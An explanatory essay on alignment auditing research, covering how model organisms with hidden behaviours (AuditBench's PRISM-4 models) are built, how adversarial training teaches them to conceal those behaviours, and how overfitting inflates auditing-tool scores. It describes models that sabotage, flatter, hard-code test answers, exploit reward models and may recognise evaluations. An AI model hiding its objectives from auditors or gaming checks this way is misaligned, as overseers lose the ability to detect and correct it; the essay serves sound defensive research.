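# How to tell whether AI auditing tools have been tuned to their test models

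## Alignment audits and the models built to test them

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation into whether an AI model has goals or habits its developers did not intend. Developers carry out these audits before release because a model may have something wrong with it even if all its answers look satisfactory. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) compares such a model to a corporate spy, whose employer can't learn the spy's agenda from the good work the spy does.

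Auditing tools range from ways of phrasing questions to instruments that read a model's internal computations. Researchers test these tools on models in which they have planted a behaviour, so they know what there is to find. These test models come in small collections, and tool builders reuse the same ones. A rising score may therefore mean that the tools have become better at auditing, or only that their builders have fitted them to incidental features of a few test models. The difference matters because the tools are meant for models where nobody knows what there is to find.

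### Why real models cannot grade an audit

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, audits a model. An automated agent holds conversations with the model, starting from about 700 short instructions that each suggest something to probe. This produces roughly 2,100 transcripts, scored for worrying behaviour. A human researcher then reads the agent's report and the most suspicious transcripts. Anthropic tried the procedure on three models trained to sabotage its work and two harmless ones. The researcher classified all five correctly within two hours, while the agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

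That last comparison was possible only because somebody knew which models were the saboteurs. With a real model, an auditor can often confirm a finding by probing further, but can't find out that way how many problems the audit missed. If the audit finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether the model is sound or the tools are poor. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a July 2025 post, treats this uncertainty about missed problems as one of the two main obstacles to auditing, along with the amount of researchers' time it takes.

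Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour, so that they can test auditing tools on them. The term comes from biology. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that genomics and neuroscience concentrate on a few heavily studied species, which lets researchers check their results against earlier work, and asks which neural network should be interpretability's equivalent of the fruit fly. In auditing research the term has a slightly different meaning. An auditing model organism is closer to a laboratory mouse bred to carry a disease, because researchers build it to have a known defect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that the practice assumes such models are similar enough to deployed ones for the findings to carry over.

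### How researchers plant a behaviour

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, then on material that makes it a usable assistant. Fine-tuning means training the resulting model further on a smaller dataset. Most model organisms are made by what *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) calls narrow fine-tuning, where the extra data concentrates on the behaviour to be planted. The simplest kind, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability of each successive token in a set of example texts.

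Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers usually train a low-rank adapter instead. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this method, which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction in each layer. The adapted model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Their shared narrow dimension is the rank. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, an unrestricted correction would have about 67 million trainable numbers, while a rank-64 correction has about one million. On GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

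Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built and released AuditBench, a suite, meaning a fixed collection of model organisms on which people develop or score auditing tools. Each of its main models starts as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, and learns to play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from a fictional company, with one hidden behaviour. The builders planted each behaviour in two ways, each using SFT and a rank-64 adapter.

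Transcript distillation trains a model on example conversations. The builders instructed a Claude model to act as PRISM-4 with a given behaviour, and used other Claude models to play the user and generate situations that would elicit it. They then removed the instruction from the resulting conversations, so that the new model learned to behave this way unprompted. For each behaviour, they used 3,000 of these conversations and 3,000 ordinary ones, which keep the model's behaviour normal the rest of the time.

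Synthetic document fine-tuning instils a behaviour indirectly, by training a model on documents that describe it. Here a Claude model wrote a background story in which researchers discover the behaviour in PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts. A second model turned these into 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations of the assistant. The new model trains on these documents much as it would on ordinary text, and then tends to act as they describe when the prompt identifies it as PRISM-4. This works reliably enough to have become a standard method.

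Both methods leave a model that is too easy to audit. It may state its planted behaviour when asked the right leading question, which researchers call confessing. In the blog post that announced the suite, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before further training, the transcript-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained models on about 51%. A model that competently hid its misalignment would presumably not confess, so the builders added a second phase, which they call adversarial training, to teach the models concealment. They had an automated interrogator question a Claude model playing PRISM-4, collected the conversations in which the Claude model confessed, and had another model rewrite the answers to remove the admission. They then trained a second adapter in one of two ways and added it to the first.

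One kind of concealment training uses SFT again, on the cleaned-up answers. The other uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from responses marked simply as desirable or undesirable (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, *KTO*, 2024). For each response, KTO divides the probability the model now gives it by the probability the starting model gave it, and takes the logarithm. Training pushes this value above a reference level for desirable responses and below it for undesirable ones, with less force as the gap widens. AuditBench used the cleaned-up answers as desirable examples and the original confessions as undesirable ones. Unlike SFT, KTO also penalises the confessions, and the KTO-trained models confess less. Both kinds of concealment training also included conversations that display the planted behaviour, to keep it from fading, so even the document-trained models had seen some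 demonstrations by the end.

Several other suites use a related method called direct preference optimization (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

A recipe is a choice of data, training objective, base model and concealment training. AuditBench uses four recipes, which combine two kinds of data with two kinds of concealment training on the same base model. Auditing success varies a good deal between them, even though the behaviours are the same.

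### Black-box and white-box tools

An auditing tool is any method that helps a person or an AI agent find out what a model does or what its developers trained it to do. Black-box tools only require sending text to a model and reading its output. White-box tools also require access to the model's weights or to its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text.

The basic black-box tool is prompting, in which the auditor writes messages, sets the background instructions (the system prompt) and reads the replies. The other black-box tools work because a chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue. With user sampling, the auditor places the marker for a user's turn and has the model write what a user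 would say next. When this was tried on an AuditBench model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the auditor knew what to try. Text completion drops the chat markers and has the model continue raw text. AuditBench also includes Petri, an open-source agent that expands short instructions into long probing conversations and gives the auditor the transcripts.

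White-box tools are harder to picture:

- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, many of which correspond to a topic or pattern a person can name.
- The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer, which shows the words that the half-finished computation favours.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes, for example one computed from the difference between honest and deceptive answers.
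- An activation oracle is a second language model trained to answer questions, in plain language, about the activations of the first.

Several of these can also run on the difference between a model organism's activations and those of the model it came from, a practice called model diffing.

AuditBench includes "scaffolded" versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. An auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them on the target and returns the results in one batch. The underlying techniques are the same, but the auditor no longer has to think of good inputs one at a time.

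### What an AuditBench score measures

The suite covers 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user or encouraging emotional attachment, can show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular settings. For example, a model might favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, invent citations on AI safety topics, or write code that passes an impossible test by hard-coding the expected answers. The builders planted each behaviour with each of the four recipes, which produced 56 models. They tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to elicit its behaviour, and all 56 showed it more than the original Llama model did. They also released versions built on Qwen 3 14B, a smaller model, but their main results cover only Llama.

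The auditor in these tests is an investigator agent, an AI agent that questions a target model and then names the behaviour it suspects. AuditBench uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small and cheap model. The agent can always use ordinary prompting, and each configuration gives it at most one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to submit ten guesses. Another language model compares these with the true behaviour, and the run counts as a success if any of the ten matches. The agent investigates each target model 16 times in each of the 13 configurations, which makes 896 runs per configuration.

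A tool's uplift is its success rate minus that of the same agent without the tool, on the same models. With prompting alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Scaffolded text completion raised the rate to 58.0%, an uplift of 22.5 percentage points and the best result of any tool. Honesty steering lowered the rate to 22.3%, an uplift of −13.2 points.

The rule doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so an agent that lists ten plausible vices gets full credit if one of them is right, and a tool's false alarms do no harm beyond wasting the agent's effort. Wrong guesses would matter more in a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can also be too strict, because the Llama model had oddities before anyone planted any, and an agent gets no credit for correctly reporting one of those.

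Perhaps more important, the score measures how well a tool works when one particular agent uses it. The builders found that several tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. For the model that hard-codes test answers, the sparse autoencoder produced a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That feature comes very close to identifying the behavior, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. A tool's score can therefore rise because its builders present its output in a form this agent handles well. That is a real improvement, but it may not carry over to a different agent or a human auditor.

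### From one test model to fifty-six

AuditBench grew out of an experiment with a single model. In that 2025 study, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing 52 fictional errors in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and found that it also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from the graders. Four teams that hadn't been told about this training tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the training data and the model's weights all succeeded, one of them with a single researcher working for 90 minutes. The fourth could only send the model messages,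 and failed after more than 70 researcher-hours.

This was a persuasive demonstration but a poor way to compare tools, because four teams of differing size and skill are a tiny sample and nobody who knows the solution can take part again. The July 2025 work on auditing agents replaced the people with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. Anthropic reported that a single investigator agent solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Another agent, built for broad probing, found seven of ten behaviours planted in a set of test models. Once an audit could be repeated hundreds of times, it made sense to ask how much each tool contributed.

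Researchers now had too few models to audit. The original model organism was a proprietary Claude model. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt it on Llama 3.3 70B and released it because they thought the field needed more public model organisms (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They used DPO instead of reinforcement learning, which is more demanding. AuditBench followed in March 2026.

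A suite of 56 models is large for this field, but this one contains only 14 different behaviours to find. Szablewski and colleagues likewise trained 61 models, and a further 96 that learned from the outputs of other models, to study three behaviours. Wang and colleagues audited 163 models that carried a total of three biases in medical reasoning. Researchers have been adding ways to plant a behaviour much faster than they have been adding new behaviours.

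Cost explains part of this. At AuditBench's rates, 14 behaviours require 84,000 conversations and 560,000 documents before concealment training begins, and one pass through all 13 configurations takes 11,648 agent runs. Most of that work is automated, however, and gets cheaper as models do. Checking the models is probably harder to scale. Someone has to establish that each model shows its behaviour, that it does not readily disclose it, and that the training had no other notable effects. Szablewski and colleagues also had to adjust training length and learning rate until the versions of each behaviour appeared about equally often, since otherwise a tool might do better on one version because the behaviour was more frequent there. Mistakes can also mean repeating much of the work. After a fault in the KTO training data came to light, AuditBench retrained every affected model and reran all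 of its experiments.

Few test models exist, so tools tend to be scored on some of the same models used to build them. AuditBench refined its tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in its published scores. Earlier, Anthropic had only one puzzle for both developing and testing its investigator agent. It took precautions against overfitting but warned that the 13% and 42% results might still not be representative.

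## What it means for a tool to be tuned to its test models

A suite of test models stands in for the models that people will later need to audit. A tool is tuned to its test models to the extent that its score on them relies on features that those later models lack. Tuning is therefore a matter of degree, and how tuned a tool is depends on which models it is meant to audit.

### General auditing skill

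Let s(m) be the probability that an investigator using a given tool identifies what is wrong with model m. The investigator, who may be a person or an AI agent, and the rule for what counts as success are the same for every model. The tool's general auditing skill is the average of s(m) over the models the investigator will have to audit, weighted by how likely each is to come up. The definition also works for uplift.

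It is hard to decide which models a tool's skill should be measured on, and the choice can change which tool is better. Suppose tool A succeeds on 60% of models that customers have fine-tuned and 20% of new frontier models (the most capable of their time), while tool B succeeds on 40% of each kind. For an auditor who expects four customer models for every frontier model, A is the better choice, with an overall success rate of 52% against B's 40%. If the proportions are reversed, A's rate drops to 28% and B is better.

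Researchers disagree about which population matters. Sheshadri and colleagues write that nobody knows which ways of training a test model best approximate the difficulty of auditing future frontier models, and they recommend validating tools on many kinds of test model. A post called *Three types of model organism* classifies AuditBench's models as worst-case organisms, which researchers make as hard to audit as they can in the hope that a technique that works on them will also work on any real model. But Sheshadri and colleagues list as a limitation that AuditBench's models are narrow fine-tunes, which may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

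Both views could be right, because AuditBench could be a worst case for prompting and an easy case for white-box tools. Concealment training makes its models harder to question, but there is no obvious reason it would remove the traces that narrow training leaves in their activations.

Others treat fine-tuned models as a target in their own right. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) call them a natural and practical setting for a tool that gets a model to describe what it learned in fine-tuning. Once trained for one starting model, the tool can inspect any number of that model's fine-tunes.

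### Three gaps between the suite and real targets

Four success rates describe how a tool's performance changes between the suite and the real world. U is the tool's rate on the used suite, meaning the one its builders developed it on. F is its expected rate on a fresh suite, with new behaviours planted by the same pipeline. R is its expected rate when other recipes plant the behaviours. T is its rate on real targets, whose behaviours arose in ordinary training. If those are the models the auditor will face, T is the tool's general auditing skill. Then

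U − T = (U − F) + (F − R) + (R − T)

F and R cancel, so this holds whatever the numbers are. The three differences are the reuse gap, the recipe gap and the planting gap. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar three-part split for image classifiers. For a hypothetical tool with rates of 60%, 52%, 40% and 30%, the gaps are 8, 12 and 10 points, and the tool would lose half of its suite score on real targets.

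The reuse gap comes from learning about particular test models. Say the suite has 25 behaviours and an early version of the tool finds 13, or 52%. The tool's builder reads the failed runs, notices two behaviours that the tool keeps missing, and adds questions that expose them. The tool now finds 15, or 60%. If the new questions don't help it find other behaviours, its expected rate on a fresh suite is still 52%.

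A test model can be fresh in some respects but not others. In one of Boëlle and colleagues' experiments, the 90 test models were trained on data that the tool had never encountered, but the tool's own training had included a description of every test model's task. Similarly, a new model with one of AuditBench's existing behaviours would be a poor test of whether a tool can find other behaviours.

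The recipe gap comes from features that a whole pipeline shares. Suppose the pipeline plants behaviours through synthetic documents, and the tool finds 52% of them. The tool also finds 46% of behaviours planted with example conversations and 34% of those planted with DPO. Weighted equally, these last two rates average 40%, so the recipe gap is 12 points. It would be 18 points if DPO were the only alternative, so a recipe gap is hard to interpret without knowing the other recipes and their weights.

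The planting gap covers the differences between deliberate planting in general and ordinary training. Suppose the tool succeeds on 40% of planted behaviours, but a quarter of those successes happen only because the model keeps raising the relevant topic in unrelated conversations. If models don't do this with naturally acquired behaviours, the success rate on those behaviours falls to 30%.

Cloud and Slocum (2025) describe something like this in *Narrow finetuning is different*. Slocum wanted to build test models for audits by fine-tuning them on documents containing false facts. The models brought up these facts in only loosely related conversations, which made the audit too easy. When the researchers mixed generic data into the training, the models still believed the false facts, but the facts seemed less prominent. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*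 (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) later measured such effects.

Any of the gaps can also be negative. Cloud and Slocum suspect that behaviours learned through narrow fine-tuning are more fragile than those learned through conventional training, and fragile behaviours might be harder to catch. They also suggest that a real model's tendency to scheme might show up in contexts unrelated to scheming, much as planted facts do, which would make the planting gap smaller than the false-facts example implies.

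### Easy suites and uneven gains

A suite can flatter every tool without misleading anyone who has to choose between them. Suppose tool A scores 60% on the suite and tool B scores 50%, and both lose 20 points on real targets. The scores exaggerate what either tool can do, but A is still better by 10 points. If instead A loses 35 points and B loses 15, A falls to 25% and B to 35%, and anyone who relied on the suite has picked the wrong tool. Writing G for a tool's total gap, U − T,

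U(A) − U(B) = (T(A) − T(B)) + (G(A) − G(B))

The part of the gap that both tools share cancels out. Uplift similarly removes any advantage that the suite gives equally to the tool and to plain prompting.

The shared part still matters for other decisions. A developer deciding whether to trust an audit that found nothing needs to know T itself, and a suite that adds 20 points to every tool's score will make the developer overconfident. An extremely easy suite is also bad for comparisons, because we can't distinguish between tools that all score close to 100%.

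Gaps can be uneven even if nobody has tuned a tool to the test models. Wang and colleagues examined 19 of the models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained, and found that the logit lens did better on those that had kept more of their general ability, with a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge. Training that damages a model may therefore make the logit lens less effective, so it could do better on an undamaged real model than its score on the test models suggests. Wang and colleagues also warn that planting can leave an obvious signature in a model's activations, which would favour certain white-box tools.

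### What tuning is not

Several other faults can make a suite's scores misleading, and some of them show up in the same numbers.

In ordinary benchmarking, contamination means a model's training data included test questions or answers. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, distinguishes this from information leaked by repeatedly checking scores on the same held-out data. The equivalent in auditing would be an investigator agent whose training data included AuditBench's published list of behaviours. Its success rate would fall on a fresh suite, so contamination can inflate a measured reuse gap even if the tool's builders never looked at a score. But contamination would help the agent with or without the tool, so much of the effect should cancel out when uplift is calculated.

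Deliberate gaming differs from tuning in its motive, which matters for deciding whom to blame but doesn't affect the size of the gap. Because AuditBench accepts ten guesses, a tool that gave the agent ten of the 14 behaviour descriptions to submit every time would succeed on 40 of the 56 models without sending the target any messages. That is 71%, compared with 58% for AuditBench's best tool. An honest builder who adds questions after reading failed runs is doing a much milder version of the same thing.

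Real targets may also be harder to audit, for instance because their behaviours are rarer or subtler. That would lower every tool's success rate, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Finally, a target model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that this could break the link between behaviour in evaluation and behaviour in deployment. It adds that some tasks would make a model suspicious in any setting. If the model also meets those tasks in deployment, that suspicion undermines the test less than suspicion caused by an artificial environment. In both cases the target's behaviour changes, which could defeat even a tool that had not been tuned at all. This would widen the planting gap if real models recognised audits more often than model organisms do.

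### Four hard cases

Suppose a tool gives a model the title of an imaginary report about PRISM-4, the fictional assistant that AuditBench's models play, and collects whatever the model writes next. This would probably work well on the suite's document-trained models, which learned from thousands of texts about PRISM-4, but it would be useless on a model whose training data never mentioned the name.

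This is tuning, but which gap it falls under depends on the pipeline. If every suite from the pipeline uses the name PRISM-4, the tool will do equally well on a fresh suite, and the whole loss will appear in the recipe gap. If the pipeline invents a new name each time, the loss will appear in the reuse gap. Anyone who reports a reuse gap therefore needs to say what the pipeline holds fixed.

A better version of the tool would use whatever name the target's system prompt supplies. It would still work if the name changed, but it would still need the training data to include documents describing the model's behaviour. People write about real AI models, and some of that text probably ends up in training data, but it is unlikely to describe a behaviour that nobody has discovered.

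A tool could also exploit low-rank adapters. An adapter changes each weight matrix in only a few directions, so a tool could subtract the starting model's weights from the target's and search those directions for the planted behaviour. Fine-tuning every weight removes this restriction, which would create a recipe gap. The tool would also need a starting model, and Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models lack a natural reference model for such comparisons.

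The closest real tool is the introspection adapter, an additional low-rank adapter that gets a fine-tuned model to describe its own planted behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained theirs on hundreds of fine-tuned versions of one starting model. AuditBench's agent succeeded in 59% of runs with it, against 53% with the next best tool they compared. They then used two AuditBench behaviours to test whether the adapter could also report behaviours already present in the starting model. With the adapter, 22% and 26% of answers named the behaviour when fine-tuning had added it later, but only 8% and 10% did when the starting model already had it. Without the adapter, no answers did. The method seems to depend heavily, though not entirely, on the behaviour being a recent addition.

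Boëlle and colleagues found that an earlier method of this kind was also fragile when they varied the adapter rank, training length or learning rate of the models it inspected. It quickly memorised the models it was trained on, and its performance on AuditBench peaked early and then declined. It became more robust when they also trained it on blends of those models.

Suppose a tool works only on fine-tuned models, but those are the models the auditor will examine. Cloud and Slocum give the example of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, through which customers narrowly train and deploy their own models. A company running such a service has the starting model, and every model it needs to audit is a fine-tune of it. Shenoy and colleagues imitated an attack on such a service by training nine models to answer encoded harmful requests. Their method identified the hidden compliance in 57.8% of attempts,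 and at least once for seven of the nine models.

For that company, a tool's reliance on fine-tuning doesn't count as tuning to the test models, because the models the company audits are fine-tuned too. The same tool would be badly tuned for auditing a new frontier model. Even for the company, the audited models still differ somewhat from the test models in how they were trained, since customers choose their own data, and a customer with something to hide might choose it carefully.

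I expect the last case to cause the most argument in practice. In this case, a tool's builders never saw the suite, but their method happens to suit its recipe. Text completion is an example. Marks and colleagues were using it a year before AuditBench came out, so the basic technique can't owe its success to reuse of the suite. Its recipe gap may still be large. On AuditBench, the scaffolded version succeeded in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, but its gains on transcript-trained models were modest. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this fits the way the models were trained, because a model that has learned from raw documents readily writes more of them.

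A similar problem affects ordinary benchmarks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 language models. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on a general knowledge test and 19 on a mathematics test. When the researchers gave every model the same additional practice on the relevant kind of task, the difference disappeared. They regard preparing a model for a type of task as legitimate, unlike training on the test questions, but it still distorts comparisons. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is useful here because it treats how close a system is to a solution at the start as something to measure separately.

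The auditing equivalent of their remedy is to let all builders adapt their tools to the recipe before the tools are compared. That would make the comparison on the suite fairer, but it wouldn't show which tool does better on models made some other way.

A tool's training mix can also favour a particular test suite. When Shenoy and colleagues included harmless role-playing models in the mix, the rate at which their adapters named AuditBench's behaviours fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many harmless examples discouraged the adapters from predicting harmful behaviour. Expecting harm helps on a suite where every model hides something concerning, but it would presumably cause false alarms if most of the audited models were harmless.

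### From a rising score to better auditing

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats validity as a property of the conclusion that people draw from a score, and not of the test itself. On that view, the thing to examine is the argument that leads from a higher score to better auditing:

1. The new version of a tool scores higher on the used suite than the old version did.
2. The improvement would also appear on a fresh suite from the same pipeline. A growing reuse gap undermines this premise.
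3. It would also appear on behaviours planted by other recipes. A growing recipe gap undermines this one.
4. It would also appear on behaviours that arose in ordinary training. Here the threat is a growing planting gap.
5. The models in premise 4 are the ones that auditors will have to audit.
6. Therefore, the new version is better at auditing.

Premises 2 to 4 depend on whether the gap has grown between versions, since a constant gap does not reduce the improvement. The table adds an older version of the invented tool from earlier for comparison.

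| Success rate on | Old version | New version | Improvement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Used suite | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| Fresh suite, same pipeline | 43% | 52% | 9 points |
| Other recipes | 35% | 40% | 5 points |
| Real targets | 28% | 30% | 2 points |

The tool improved by 2 points, but the reported improvement is 15. The growing reuse gap accounts for 6 points of the 13-point difference, the recipe gap for 4 and the planting gap for 3.

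The dispute about populations concerns premise 5. A company that audits only its customers' fine-tunes could drop premises 4 and 5 and argue directly from premise 3, provided the other recipes resemble what its customers do. The argument also leaves out a practical step, from the agent in the benchmark to whoever will use the tool. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that even a well-supported claim about a capability does not by itself show that a benchmark result will hold in practice.

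Researchers can test premises 2 and 3 by building more model organisms. Premise 4 is much harder to test, because doing so requires real models with known faults that nobody planted. The available examples have already been found, so they are probably easier to find than the faults auditors are still missing.

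## How reusing the same test models inflates scores

A builder who tries several versions of a tool and keeps the one that scores highest can end up with a score above the tool's true success rate, even without looking at what the test models do. This inflation is part of the reuse gap, because it disappears when the same tool faces new behaviours from the same pipeline. It can grow much larger if the builder uses each result to guide the next version, and larger still if the builder reads the test models' transcripts.

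### Picking the best of several noisy scores

Suppose a tool's success rate varies from one planted behaviour to another with a standard deviation of 0.35. Variation on this scale is plausible. With prompting alone, Sheshadri and colleagues found that AuditBench's agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. The suite's 14 behaviours are a small sample of those the pipeline could have planted, so a tool's average depends partly on which 14 the suite happens to include. The typical size of this sampling error, the standard error, is

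0.35 / √14 = 0.0935 ≈ 0.094

or a little over 9 percentage points.

Suppose a builder tries 20 versions of the tool that are all equally good. Each version's score is the true success rate plus an error, so the version with the highest score is the one with the most favorable error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the most favorable of the 20 averages 1.87 standard errors above zero. That version's score is therefore about 17 points too high on average (1.87 × 9.35).

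In practice the errors won't be independent, because all 20 versions are tested on the same behaviours, and a behaviour that is easy for one version is usually easy for the others. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of 0.8, 80% of the variance is shared by all of them. This shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so it doesn't affect which version wins. The remaining 20% has a standard deviation of √0.2 × 9.35 ≈ 4.2 points, so the winner's score is about 8 points too high on average (1.87 × 4.2).

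| Equally good versions tried | Inflation of the best score, independent errors | Inflation with correlation 0.8 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 11 points | 5 points |
| 20 | 17 points | 8 points |
| 100 | 23 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 30 points | 14 points |

Reporting uplift instead of the raw success rate doesn't reduce the inflation, because the common error that uplift largely removes wasn't causing it.

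Keeping the highest scorer is still a sensible way to choose a version, but it is a mistake to report its whole lead as progress. If the versions' true success rates differ with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the correlation is again 0.8, the best of 20 will score about 11 points above the average version, and about 5 of those points will reflect a higher true success rate.

The differences between tools on AuditBench are too large for this kind of luck to explain. Under the same assumptions, the best and worst of 13 equally good configurations would typically differ by about 14 points, whereas the published scores range from 22.3% to 58.0%. Readers are more likely to mistake luck for real progress when a builder finds a modest improvement after many attempts, particularly if the builder doesn't report how many.

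Automation makes it easy to make many attempts. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested programs that automatically revise an AI agent to raise its score on a set of tasks. One of these optimisers, GEPA, made strong gains on the tasks it was tuned on, but the gains transferred weakly or even negatively to new tasks. The paper points out that, with enough search, an optimiser can find changes that raise the score on a fixed set of tasks but don't improve performance on others, or even hurt it.

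### Why more runs do not replace more behaviours

AuditBench's 16 runs per model add up to 64 per behaviour and 896 per configuration. Runs on the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together, so most of them add little information about how the tool would do on a different behaviour. The standard error is therefore larger than the 1.7 points expected from 896 independent runs with a success rate near 50%.

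The variance of the average score is

(variance between behaviours + variance between runs ÷ runs per behaviour) ÷ number of behaviours

With a 50% success rate, a single run on a randomly chosen behaviour has a variance of 0.25. Differences between behaviours account for 0.35² = 0.1225 of this, and luck within a behaviour accounts for the remaining 0.1275. The 64 runs remove almost all of the variance due to luck, but they don't reduce the variance due to differences between behaviours.

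| Behaviours | Runs per behaviour | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | 1 | 13.4 points |
| 14 | 64 | 9.4 points |
| 14 | unlimited | 9.4 points |
| 28 | 1 | 9.4 points |
| 28 | 64 | 6.7 points |

The effective sample size of a suite is the number of independent trials that would give the same precision. Here, 64 runs on each of 14 behaviours are about as informative as one run on each of 28 behaviours, so the effective sample size is about 28. Even an unlimited number of runs per behaviour would give barely more precision than 64.

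Repeat runs show how well a tool works on these 14 behaviours, which helps in finding out why it fails. Planting each behaviour with four recipes shows whether the tool depends on one recipe, but neither method adds new behaviours. The calculation also assumes that the 14 behaviours are a random sample of what the pipeline could plant. If the suite's builders favoured a certain kind of behaviour, the real uncertainty is greater.

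### Guarantees for tools fixed in advance

The estimates so far assume a particular standard deviation and a bell curve. Hoeffding's inequality needs neither. It requires only that the behaviours are independent draws, that each contributes a success rate between 0 and 1, and that the builder fixed the tool before anyone drew them. For n behaviours, the probability that the suite average misses the true average by t or more is then at most

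2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting this equal to δ, the acceptable chance of error, gives a margin of

t = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin with 14 behaviours is 0.36, so a score of 60% is compatible with a true success rate from 24% to 96%. This margin is pessimistic because the inequality allows for the worst possible spread of success rates. If the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.35, the usual statistical margin would be about 0.20.

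If the builder fixes k tools in advance, the chance that at least one of them misses by t or more is at most k times as large. Statisticians call this step a union bound, and it replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2k/δ):

t = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

| Tools fixed in advance | Margin with 14 behaviours | Margin with 10,000 test items |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.79 | 0.030 |

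The margin of error grows slowly as more tools are tested, because k appears inside a logarithm. A million tools can be tested on a benchmark with 10,000 items, and every score will still be within 3 points of its true value. With 14 behaviours, the margin is already very wide for a single tool, and at k = 100 a score of 50% is consistent with any true value.

### When results guide the next version

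Builders usually change a tool after seeing its score, then test it again on the same models, a practice called adaptive reuse. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the systematic study of how this affects statistical guarantees.

A hypothetical tool with 20 switches, such as whether it asks short or long questions, shows the problem. One position of each switch raises the success rate by 5 points on a random half of all behaviours and lowers it by 5 on the rest, and the other position does the reverse. Averaged over all behaviours, the switches make no difference. But on any particular set of 14 behaviours, one position of a switch usually scores slightly higher, and choosing it appears to add about 1 point compared with a random setting.

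A builder who sets only the most promising switch and leaves the others at random gains about 3 points on the suite. Testing all 20 switches one at a time, then setting each to its better-looking position, gains about 21 points. These figures ignore noise between runs, which would reduce the effect somewhat. Neither gain reflects a real improvement in the tool. With 10,000 behaviours, the same 20-switch procedure would gain less than 1 point.

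The union bound covers the 20 comparisons, each of which is only slightly wrong, but it doesn't cover the final tool, which wasn't on the list. The test results determined which of 2²⁰ possible combinations, about a million, the builder ended up with. A valid guarantee has to cover every tool the builder might have ended up with. After k two-way results there can be 2ᵏ such tools, and the logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k, so the margin grows roughly with √(k/n) instead of √(ln k / n).

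This worst case can occur. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) gives an example in which a scientist looks for a formula that predicts one quantity from many others, though all of them are unrelated. In the sample, each of the others has a chance correlation with the target that is too small to pass a test. The scientist combines them all, giving each the sign of its chance correlation, and the combined formula passes easily. *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis* (Elder, 2017) gives the resulting error as about √(k/n) and notes that similar attacks work on the scores of machine-learning competitions.

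For k = 100 questions and n = 10,000 items, √(k/n) is 0.10, while √(ln k / n) is 0.02. With n = 14 behaviours, √(k/n) reaches 1 after 14 questions. These figures leave out constants, but they show how quickly a small suite could stop being useful if a builder made the worst possible use of it.

Dwork and colleagues point out that a single adaptive step can be enough to cause overfitting if the earlier questions reveal nearly all of the data. The standard remedy is to collect fresh data for each new question, so the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of questions.

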